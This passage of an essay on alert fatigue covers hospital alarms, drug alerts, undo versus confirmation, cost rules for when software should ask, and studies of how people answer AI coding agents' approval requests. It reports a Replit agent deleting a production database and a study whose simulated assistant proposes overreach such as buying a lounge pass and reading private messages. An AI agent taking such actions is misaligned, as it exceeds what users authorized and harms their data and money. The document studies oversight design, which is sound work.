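Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of the shift. Tiredness or habituation could explain this, because hours worked and alarms heard increase together. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to pointless alarms may matter more than recent exposure, whereas their earlier study had emphasized exposure in the previous two hours.

Bonafide said that the nurses' intuition about which alarms mattered was correct. In a commentary on the study, Sowan and Reed called the long response times "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital. The two views are compatible. Nurses may be good at sorting alarms in general, but 50 actionable alarms are too few to show how often they misjudge a serious alarm that seems unremarkable.

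The same doubt applies to unanswered alarms. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) reports that nurses on one children's unit did not respond to 67% of alarms, often because they saw no need for further assessment or treatment.

A newer Swedish study found a much smaller effect of alarm numbers. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments over two months. About 86% were technical alarms, for problems such as loose electrodes. Staff confirmed half of the most severe alarms within 11 seconds and half of the less severe ones within 132 seconds. The researchers estimated that 100 extra alarms an hour would add less than a second to the typical response time for a severe alarm and about 21 seconds for a less severe one.

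This suggests that staff prioritize urgent alarms at the expense of others, as the pipeline and refinery operators did in simulations. But confirming an alarm shows only that somebody pressed a button. Johansson and colleagues could not determine which alarms were false or whether any delay affected a patient. In interviews, staff said that false alarms were common and that people sometimes ignored alarms when busy. One nurse compared the situation to the boy who cried wolf.

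*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a 2025 survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, found no significant difference in self-reported alarm fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. The sample was small, and nurses in both groups may have had years of exposure to alarms, so the survey does not settle whether more exposure increases fatigue.

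### Deaths linked to alarms

The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, issued the warning *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* in 2013. The warning describes a 60-year-old man who died in 2010 after a falling branch injured his head. His rising heart rate and falling blood oxygen both set off alarms, but staff responded only after about an hour, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing.

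The Joint Commission received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths. It also cites 566 alarm-related deaths in a Food and Drug Administration database between January 2005 and June 2010. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies medical technology, gives 216 reports for the same period, but it counts only reports from manufacturers, although the database also takes them from hospitals.

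Reporting to the Joint Commission is mostly voluntary, and the Commission warns against using its figures to estimate how common such events are. The figures are also poor for estimating how many deaths resulted from habituation, since people can't become habituated to alarms that are absent or that they can't hear. The contributing factors in the 98 events included alarms that staff had wrongly turned off (36 events), absent or inadequate alarm systems (30), alarms that people couldn't hear in all areas (25) and improper settings (21). The Joint Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but gives no count for it. Alarm fatigue may explain why staff turned off some of the alarms, since people often silence a device because it has sounded too many times.

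### Reducing bedside alarms

Hospitals can reduce alarms by widening the limits that trigger them, delaying the sound in case the problem passes, or improving the signal with better skin preparation and fresh electrodes. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adjusting limits and preparing the skin properly cut heart-related alarms by 9% to 50%.

The alarm records give a rough idea of what each change could achieve. In Bonafide and colleagues' first study, 460 heart-rate alarms made up 19% of the alarms about patients' condition, and only about two of the 460 were actionable. Much wider heart-rate limits would therefore have removed a large share of the non-actionable alarms, though a hospital would want to know what the two actionable ones were before widening its limits.

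Delaying alarms looks promising when the changes that trigger them are often brief. One of the units Drew and colleagues studied also monitored the ST segment, a part of the heart tracing that can reveal poor blood supply to the heart. Of its 6,196 ST alarms, 80% ended within 30 seconds and 91% within a minute, while the sign that doctors look for lasts at least a minute. A one-minute delay would have silenced nine in ten of these alarms and delayed the rest by a minute. Whether a delay is acceptable depends, as with software warnings, on how much harm can happen during it, and a one-minute delay would be reckless for a stopped heart.

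Fresh electrodes help when a dried-out electrode causes a poor signal, but they probably would not have helped the patient who accounted for 45% of the alarms Drew and colleagues checked. One of that patient's leads had a strong enough signal, so the remedy was software that used every available lead.

Training has had modest results. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of alarms that intensive care nurses handled effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after they received a manual. The study counted a response as ineffective if the nurse silenced the alarm without investigating, responded late or ignored it.

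None of these studies tested whether fewer alarms led to fewer deaths or injuries. That would take a very large trial, because emergencies are rare even in intensive care. Alarm counts are much easier to collect, but a hospital can lower them by switching off useful alarms.

New wearable monitors may make the problem worse. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that examined alerts from these devices. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Some hospitals had disabled or avoided the alarms because they had learned from experience that nurses could not sustain the burden.

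### Drug alerts that prescribers override

Researchers on prescribing software report an override rate, the share of alerts that prescribers dismiss in order to go ahead. It corresponds to the click-through rate for browser warnings. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates between 49% and 96%, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017).

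Doctors can be right to override an alert, so a high override rate doesn't necessarily mean a high error rate. A doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs together for years without trouble, or may plan to watch for side effects. Ancker and colleagues accept that many overrides are appropriate because prescribers know things the electronic record doesn't contain. Experts would have to review patients' charts one at a time to find the share that are appropriate, which is impractical for a million alerts.

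Acceptance also depends on who receives the alert. In Ancker and colleagues' data, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and doctors 0.2%, although both worked in the same clinics with the same software. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for patient complexity. They suggest two explanations that have little to do with how often alerts appear. Nurse practitioners may defer to the software more because they have less training in pharmacology, or they may follow guidelines more closely.

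### Workload or repetition

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. The overload explanation is that clinicians have too much information and too little time to pick out what matters. The desensitization explanation, which resembles habituation, is that each alert loses its effect as people keep seeing it. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who had received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening.

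The results differed by measure:

- **Amount of work:** clinicians who saw more patients or had more appointments were no less likely to accept reminders.
- **Reminders per appointment:** each additional reminder went with a 30% fall in the likelihood of acceptance.
- **Repeats:** each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient within the year went with a 10% fall.
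- **Time since launch:** of six new reminders, only one started with a peak in acceptance and then declined. It was for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably had the vaccine already.

Drug alerts showed similar tendencies, but clinicians accepted so few of them that there was little room for a decline.

Ancker and colleagues conclude that uninformative alerts and complex work cause alert fatigue, and report no evidence of desensitization. Their comparison is useful, but it separates these explanations less cleanly than their conclusion suggests. They treat a repeated reminder as a sign of low information, but it is also a repeated stimulus, so habituation would predict the same fall in acceptance.

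Low acceptance may also cause repeated reminders. A clinician who dismisses a reminder about a cancer test will probably see it again at the patient's next visit, while one who orders the test may not. In the records, clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88% of its later appearances for that patient, compared with 52% for those who first accepted it. Chrome's certificate warnings had the same problem, because people who kept visiting a faulty site kept adding to the count of ignored warnings.

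Habituation would also have been hard to detect in the test of new reminders. These clinicians typically received over 4,000 reminders a year, so their response to a new one in the familiar format may already have weakened through generalization. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that such heavy exposure could have hidden both effects. In another study they cite, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

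The result for workload doesn't rule out time pressure either, because workload was measured by the number of patients a clinician saw in a year, not by whether she was running late when a reminder appeared. Most of the reminders appeared as she opened the patient's record, which may be a poor moment. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared at that point because they had opened the record to do something else. One participant reported no fatigue from the hospital's poor alerts because staff there had stopped relying on them, which a survey of fatigue would record as a good result.

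Whichever explanation is right, an AI agent adds to a developer's burden if it asks again about a command she has already approved in the same project and circumstances, and she probably learns nothing new from the repeated question.

### Removing alerts and blocking orders

Some hospitals have removed alerts that seldom matter. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff removed irrelevant alerts. As with Chrome's stored answers, the rate could have fallen without any change in attention. For example, it would have fallen by this much if the hospital had removed half of its alerts and pharmacists had been overriding all of those.

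A hard stop, by contrast, prevents the prescriber from continuing. In a randomized trial published in 2010, Brian Strom's team at the University of Pennsylvania tested one for prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can cause severe bleeding in people who take warfarin. Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part. Those in the hard-stop group had to phone the pharmacy to go ahead, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, while the others followed the hospital's standard practice.

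Penn Medicine reports that about 8,826 prescriptions triggered 342 alerts. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of the alerts in the hard-stop group, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But four patients in the hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for an antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* says the delays lasted up to three days. Penn Medicine says none of the four patients was harmed. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, the university's review board stopped the trial after six months and the hospital abandoned the warning.

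The hard-stop group received 194 alerts, so the difference between the groups amounts to about 85 extra orders that clinicians dropped. Treatment was seriously delayed in four cases, or about one for every 21 of those orders, even though the phone call was supposed to let necessary orders through. Whether dropping the orders was worth the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled, which the trial's main measure could not show. The hard stop resembles the retyping dialog that cut approvals of dangerous and harmless permissions alike, because it blocked necessary orders as well as careless ones.

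Later evidence on drug alerts is more favourable overall. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. Only some reported patient outcomes, and most of those found a benefit. Besides the Pennsylvania trial, the review describes one report of harm, in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart surgery. Doctors there may have followed the alert as intended, in which case the hospital could have mistaken a low override rate for success.

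## Choosing between acting, undo, asking and warning

The hard stop in Pennsylvania prevented many risky orders but delayed treatment for four patients, so the hospital had to weigh the harm from risky orders against the harm from delays. Software designers face a similar trade-off when a program is about to do something that might be wrong. The program can go ahead, go ahead and offer undo, ask first, or show a warning that doesn't need an answer.

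### Thresholds for acting and asking

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz chooses between options by their expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. His example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her, or filled in an appointment for her to check.

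Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. The values below are invented, on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1:

| Option | Value if she wants the action | Value if she doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1 − 0.6*p* |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.1*p* |
| Act | 1.0 | 0 | *p* |

With these values, the program should do nothing when *p* is below about 29%, ask when it is between about 29% and 89%, and act when it is above about 89%. If the program can't ask, it should act whenever *p* is above 62.5%.

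The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be more certain before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. Asking can also become too annoying to be worthwhile. If both values for asking in the table fell by 0.2, asking would be best only between about 57% and 67%, and if they fell by 0.25, it would never be best.

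LookOut also had milder options. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the most relevant week, in line with Horvitz's advice to do less but do it correctly. In manual mode, it could put a red check mark on its icon instead of acting. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a while. A coding agent can't do that if it needs the answer to continue.

More importantly, approval requests are harder to answer reliably than LookOut's questions. A LookOut user knows whether she wants to schedule a meeting, but a developer has to work out whether a command is safe, and she may not read it. If she approves everything, asking her has the same result as acting without asking, and it wastes her time.

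### The case for undo

Jef Raskin, who created Apple's Macintosh project, thought that people would inevitably stop reading routine confirmations. In an email, Raskin (2002) defined a gesture as an action that a person, once started, finishes without conscious thought. A beginner types the letter "t" as one gesture, while a more experienced typist types the whole word "the" as one. Similarly, someone who often deletes files learns to press "delete" and then "OK" as a single gesture, and so confirms the deletion without thinking about it.

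Raskin's book *The Humane Interface* recommends a general undo command instead of confirmation boxes. *Undo me!* (2000), a Salon article about the book, describes how the article's writer lost the minutes of a board meeting. He meant to beam them from his Palm Pilot, a pocket computer, to a colleague's, but chose "Delete Memo" by mistake. He then misread the confirmation box as a question about beaming and clicked "OK".

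He did look at the box, so this wasn't quite the reflex that Raskin describes, but undo would have saved the minutes in either case. Its main advantage over a better dialog is that it can help someone who clicked by habit, someone who was tired, and someone like Grigorev who had reasoned from a false premise, as long as they notice the mistake in time.

Raskin's son Aza makes the same case in List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. He argues that a louder warning only makes people want to get rid of it faster. Players of the game Guild Wars have to type a character's name before they can delete it, and he thinks this makes them concentrate on typing instead of on whether they want to delete the character. Jef Raskin had similarly written, in a correction to his book on the publisher's site InformIT, that even an unpredictable confirmation can't prevent the habit unless it draws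 attention back to the decision.

The experiments on dialog design only partly support this. Some people retyped "Miicr0s0ft" without noticing the misspelling, but retyping also cut installations from the fake publisher by about half. Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, calls confirmation "completely ineffective". That fits the plain dialog in the retyping experiment, which people accepted about equally often for fake and genuine software, but it understates how well the better designs worked. None of these experiments compared confirmation with undo, so the case for undo rests mainly on reasoning and examples.

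Undo is also hard to build, because the software has to track every change to the user's data. Salon reports that the Palm's undo command could reverse edits to a memo but couldn't bring back a deleted one. A partial undo like this can mislead people who have seen it work on text into assuming that it works on everything.

### Granting permission without a question

Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How to Ask for Permission*, put reversibility first in a procedure for deciding how phone apps should get permission to do things:

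1. **Automatic:** If the user can easily reverse the action, or its abuse would be merely annoying, the phone allows it. The user can see which app was responsible.
2. **Part of the task:** If the user normally starts the action herself or can alter it, the phone builds the permission into what she is doing. For example, she gives an app access to certain photos by picking them.
3. **A question:** Otherwise the phone asks when the app needs the permission.
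4. **A warning at installation:** This is the last resort, for actions that must work later without the user's immediate approval. A security app that erases the messages on a stolen phone is one example.

Felt and colleagues applied the procedure to 83 smartphone permissions, after surveying 3,115 users about which ones they considered minor. They assigned 55% to automatic approval, 23% to approval through the task itself, 16% to questions and 6% to installation warnings. In the 20 most popular free iPhone apps, users would have seen an average of one question for every four apps. This shows that most permissions don't need an interruption, but the researchers didn't test whether people would read the remaining questions more carefully.

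In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues developed the idea of building permission into the task. In their design, an app that needs the camera includes a camera button that the operating system controls. Pressing the button takes the picture and grants access, so the user doesn't answer a separate question. The app can't press the button itself or cover part of it with a misleading label. The button works only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 0.2 seconds, which stops an app from placing it under a finger that is about to tap something else.

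The researchers examined 100 popular Android apps and concluded that 95 could work without permanent access to the user's data and devices. They also surveyed 186 people about apps that use the camera, location or text messages. Most thought an app should not have access before they pressed the relevant button, and many wrongly believed apps already worked this way. A malicious app could still trick people into pressing a real button, for instance by using location buttons as the circles in a game of tic-tac-toe.

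Both approaches are harder to apply to AI agents. A phone has separate permissions for the camera and the calendar, but a coding agent may have a single permission to run commands, which covers both listing a folder and deleting a database. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) note in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a request like "fix this bug" is too vague to settle which actions the developer has authorized. Her own act can grant permission for a specific step only if she chooses that step, for example by selecting the files the agent may change.

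### When asking pays

Felt and colleagues' procedure doesn't weigh the cost of a question against the harm it prevents. A simple rule can do this. Let *q* be the chance that an action causes harm, *L* the loss if it does, *r* the reviewer's catch rate and *c* the cost of asking, including the interruption. (These letters replace the ones in earlier formulas.)

If the agent simply acts, the expected loss is *qL*. If it asks, the reviewer stops a share *r* of the harmful actions, which reduces the expected loss to (1 − *r*)*qL*, but every question costs *c*. Asking therefore pays when:

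*q* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose *q* is 1%, *L* is $500 and *c* is $1 (one minute of a developer's time at $60 an hour). Acting without asking or offering undo has an expected loss of $5 per action.

| Option | Loss prevented per action | Cost of asking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a reviewer who catches 90% | $4.50 | $1.00 | $3.50 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6% | $0.68 | $1.00 | −$0.32 |
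| Offer an undo that reverses 80% of the loss | $4.00 | None | $4.00 |

The 13.6% figure comes from an experiment with AI agents' approval requests, which the next section describes. In this example, asking costs $1 and can prevent at most a $5 loss, so it saves money only if the reviewer catches more than 20% of harmful actions. Undo does better than even the careful reviewer, and a perfect reviewer would only match it, though the table leaves out the cost of building undo.

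Undo also makes asking less worthwhile. Once it has reduced the expected loss to $1, even a perfect reviewer can save at most $1, which is no more than the question costs. A designer who adds undo should therefore reconsider the existing confirmation.

The same rule can apply to a warning that doesn't stop the action, which takes less attention than a question but usually has a lower catch rate. If a brief notice took five cents' worth of attention and prevented 5% of the harm, it would save 25 cents, for a net gain of 20 cents, whereas asking the inattentive reviewer produces a loss. Warnings also work well with undo, because people can't reverse an action they don't know has happened.

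The rule leaves out safe actions that the reviewer refuses by mistake. If she refuses a share *f* of safe actions and each of these refusals costs *K*, asking is worthwhile only when *qrL* is greater than *c* + (1 − *q*)*fK*. With *f* at 5% and *K* at $20, mistaken refusals would cost about $0.99 per request and cut the careful reviewer's net gain to $2.51. The rule also assumes that *r* is fixed. The case where catch rates fall with each request is covered in a later section.

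### Four actions

The next table applies the rule to four actions, again assuming a 1% chance of harm and a $1 cost for asking. The losses are invented, and so is the share of each loss that a safeguard could prevent: 90% for an undo link after archiving, 30% for a half-minute delay before an email goes out, 50% for holding a payment for a day, and 90% for a separate database backup.

| Action | Loss if harmful | Expected loss | Net gain from asking, 90% catch rate | Net gain from asking, 13.6% catch rate | Saved by undo, delay or backup |
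|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive an email | $10 | $0.10 | −$0.91 | −$0.99 | $0.09 |
| Send an email | $300 | $3 | $1.70 | −$0.59 | $0.90 |
| Pay an invoice | $4,000 | $40 | $35 | $4.44 | $20 |
| Delete a database | $100,000 | $1,000 | $899 | $135 | $900 |

Asking the user before archiving an email can't be worth a dollar, because the expected loss is only ten cents. The agent should archive it and leave an undo link. Whether to ask before sending an email depends on how carefully the user reads. With these values, asking is worthwhile for losses above about $111 if the user catches 90% of harmful actions, but only above about $735 if she catches 13.6%.

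Asking about the invoice is worthwhile even with the inattentive reviewer, but asking her would still leave nearly $35 of the $40 expected loss. The rule only shows that asking is better than acting without a safeguard, so an action that passes it may still need more protection.

This is clearer in the database example. The inattentive reviewer prevents $136 of the $1,000 expected loss, while the backup prevents $900. Asking is still worthwhile with the backup in place, because even the inattentive reviewer would prevent $13.60 of the remaining $100 expected loss at a cost of $1. The agent's developers should set up the backup first and then have the agent ask as well.

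### Delays, previews, limits and refusal

A delay gives the user time to cancel an irreversible action. An email program, for example, can hold a message for half a minute and show a "cancel" button. One reader of Aza Raskin's article argued that people almost always realize within a second or two that they have destroyed their own work. That may be true of a slip of the hand, but a delay won't help someone who has misunderstood a command notice the mistake sooner. Another reader objected that delays would annoy people who use email for urgent business. A half-minute delay does nothing when an agent is unattended, so the action would have to wait until somebody returns.

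A preview lets people see and change an action before it happens. Felt and colleagues describe how an iPhone app could write a text message but had to show it to the user, who could edit it before pressing "send". They expect users to pay more attention to such a screen because it is part of the task. This is plausible for a message the user cares about, but people might stop reading previews too if an agent drafted fifty messages a day for them.

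Spending limits reduce the possible loss without relying on the reviewer to catch mistakes. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, treat budget caps as one of several nested limits on an agent, along with file and network restrictions. In the example above, a $100 limit on unapproved payments would keep the expected loss from each one to $1 or less, so a $1 question could never save more than it costs. The agent could pay small invoices without asking and ask about larger ones. It would also need a daily limit, because twenty wrong payments of $100 cost as much as one of $2,000. Huang and Zhou warn that individually safe actions can be dangerous in combination, and that tighter limits make an agent less capable.

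Huang and Zhou propose sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Their design for approval requests first blocks some dangerous actions unconditionally, then allows low-risk ones automatically and asks a person only about the rest. They present this as a design pattern and don't test whether it prevents harm.

The asking rule can be extended to cover refusal. If an action is worth *B* to the user when it is safe, refusing outright is better than asking when (1 − *q*)*B* is less than (1 − *r*)*qL* + *c*. For the database without a backup, a deletion would have to be worth more than about $102 to justify asking a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions, and more than about $874 with a reviewer who catches 13.6%. The case for refusal is therefore stronger when people answer less carefully. The developer could still delete the database herself, which takes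 more effort but is harder to do by reflex.

### Where undo fails

Undo works only if somebody notices the harm while it is still reversible. Salon describes a man who accidentally changed the year of a credit card charge from 1999 to 1909 in Quicken, an accounting program without undo. He spent several hours working out why the transaction had disappeared. If he had made other changes after the mistake, a command that reversed only the latest one would have helped little, and he would have needed a record of earlier changes.

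In the $500 example, suppose that people notice the harm soon enough to use undo in only half of cases, and that undo still reverses 80% of the loss when they do. Undo then saves $2 instead of $4, leaving an expected loss of $3. Asking the careful reviewer becomes worthwhile again, but asking the inattentive one still isn't. The smaller saving is also a reason to keep deleted data for longer than users are likely to take to discover a mistake.

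Undo can't make someone forget what they have read. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong person, deleting the sender's copy doesn't help. The system has to prevent the harm beforehand by asking the user, limiting the agent's access to the list or refusing to send it. Undo can also create a privacy problem, because the software has to keep data that the user wanted to delete. The reader who thought that people notice such mistakes within a second or two also suggested telling them that they can reverse a deletion for the next ten minutes. That limit would reduce how long the software keeps the data, but it would also give people less time to notice a mistake.

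Other people make undo more complicated. A reader who used a shared text editor described accidentally deleting passages that others had written. Even if the editor had offered undo, it was unclear who should be able to restore the text, or what should happen if somebody had typed in its place. Once an agent has paid a fraudulent invoice, getting the money back depends on the bank and on whether the recipient has already moved it. Amazon's staff took about a day to restore Grigorev's database, and his students lost that time.

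### Guessing the risk

The asking rule is only as precise as the values of *q* and *L*, which in practice are often guesses. In the $500 example, asking the careful reviewer is worthwhile if more than about 0.22% of the actions are harmful, and asking the inattentive one only if more than about 1.5% are. Few developers could say with confidence whether the harm rate for a new kind of command is above or below those thresholds. If the true chance of harm were 0.1% instead of 1%, even a perfect reviewer would prevent only 50 cents of loss for each $1 question.

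Undo is less sensitive to this uncertainty because it takes almost none of the user's time unless something goes wrong. At a 0.1% chance of harm, it would still save 40 cents per action, which is probably worthwhile if the software can store a copy for a fraction of a cent.

People also disagree about what counts as a serious loss. Participants in Roesner and colleagues' survey worried less about apps using their location than about apps using the camera or sending text messages, but someone hiding from a violent former partner might rank location first. A survey average, like the one Felt and colleagues used to identify minor permissions, could therefore be a good default but dangerously wrong for some users. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that an agent can't infer a user's risk tolerance from her instructions alone.

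Horvitz dealt with this by letting LookOut's users enter their own values for each outcome or set the two thresholds directly. Wang and colleagues found that 16 of the 21 agent systems they examined let users set boundaries on what the agent may do, but warn that these boundaries tend to widen over time. Each click on "always allow" adds to what the agent can do without asking, and little in these systems narrows it again. They report that the coding platform Replit's agent deleted a production database in July 2025 because its configuration gave it write access to live data during a development task.

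## How people answer approval requests from AI agents

Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in April 2026 and found that 15 asked users to approve individual actions. In Claude Code, a single task, such as reorganizing a program's login code, could produce dozens of requests. The most detailed records of how people answer these requests come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code.

### Approvals, standing rules and interruptions

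In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests. In August, it reported 97%. The company doesn't explain the increase, which doesn't by itself show that users were reading requests less carefully. Users were much more likely to reject plans, turning down 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It's unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so either about 48% or about 24% of users could have had such a broad rule. At some point, 62% of users had turned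 off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

The 97% therefore covers only the requests that people still saw. Standing rules mostly remove requests that the user would have approved, so they should lower the approval rate among the rest. But the reported rate was higher in August than in March.

Experienced users let the agent act without asking more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarizes a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. According to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints part of the study,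 people with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the change, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Interruptions would probably rise somewhat even if users paid no more attention, because someone who has turned off approval requests can only object by interrupting. Interrupting works well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong problem, but it usually comes too late to stop a quick deletion.

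### A dangerous command among ordinary requests

Usage records can't show how often people catch dangerous requests, so Anthropic ran a seeded test, published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

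The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that reviews actions automatically, and it blocked 89% of them. The full breakdown follows from the counts that Anthropic published:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
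| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier wrongly allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, so having one of these testers check whatever the classifier allowed would have caught only about 5% of its misses.

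Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation or tiredness would produce such a decline, but the decline accounts for only a small part of the testers' failure. If they had kept their early catch rate throughout, they would have caught about 17% of the dangerous commands overall instead of 13.6%.

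The early misses need another explanation. The testers may have brought habits from other software, or may not have understood the commands. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, while the caption of its chart calls them developers, so it is unclear how much they knew about shell commands. They may also have understood a command and decided it couldn't hurt anything in a test environment.

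### How far to trust the 13.6%

The last explanation is the most serious problem for the test, because the testers had no code or data of their own at stake. Many people in an earlier laboratory test of browser warnings gave similar reasons for clicking through them. A developer working on her own customers' records might well read more carefully.

Other features of the test probably made the commands easier to catch. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a dangerous command in real use might differ from a safe one by a single folder name. The catch rate in ordinary work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

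Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomly assigned how many requests each tester saw before the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command late could have been the careless ones, who would have missed it at any point, and this could explain the fall from 17% to 5%. Someone who approves everything without reading gets through requests quickly, so she may reach her fiftieth while a careful tester is still on her twentieth. Placing the command at a random position for each tester, and counting those who left before reaching it, would solve the problem. Anthropic also doesn't report how many testers were in the late group, so the 5% could rest on a small number of people.

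For its comparison with the classifier, Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, which the better experiments on dialogs measured. It doesn't say how many different commands the test used, or whether the classifier's developers had seen them while building it.

Anthropic published the result in an article explaining why it was replacing approval requests with its own classifier, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, responded on his blog the next day. He accepted that constant requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader claims about resistance to attacks. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the seeded test.

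### A comparison with everyday tasks

The closest independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), had a much higher catch rate. Yan recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

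One group approved or refused every action. A second saw only the actions that an AI model had flagged. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

| | Approved every action | Automated review first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
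| Average requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach requests approved when shown | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who saw every request blocked about 60% of the overreach, more than four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. But the two figures measure different things. Yan's study used only 18 requests, written in plain language, and more than a third of them were overreach. Participants had also just answered questions about similar actions. On the other hand, some of the overreach was harmless or even welcome. In the group that saw every request, 88% approved a phone call to confirm a flight, and it would be unfair to count that as a failure of attention.

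The group with automated review gives the best evidence on whether false alarms lead people to approve overreach. The model flagged all seven overreach actions and only three necessary ones, so 70% of the requests this group saw were overreach, compared with 39% in the group that saw every action. If unnecessary requests were the main reason people approved overreach, the group with automated review should have refused more of it. It refused slightly less, though a difference that small could be chance. It also spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with about 8 in the other group, but the model had already removed most of the easy requests.

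The group that wrote its own rules blocked the least overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 were approved by the participant on request and 15 were permitted by an "allow" rule. The comparison is slightly weaker than a fully randomized one because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a user is catching unwanted actions.

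### What developers say about their own approvals

Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands and connecting to outside services. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not significant.

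The 61% includes everyone who often approved at least one of the seven types of action without close review. The shares for individual types were lower, ranging from 21% of all respondents for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other connected services. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar and low-risk, but that defence is weaker for reading sensitive files.

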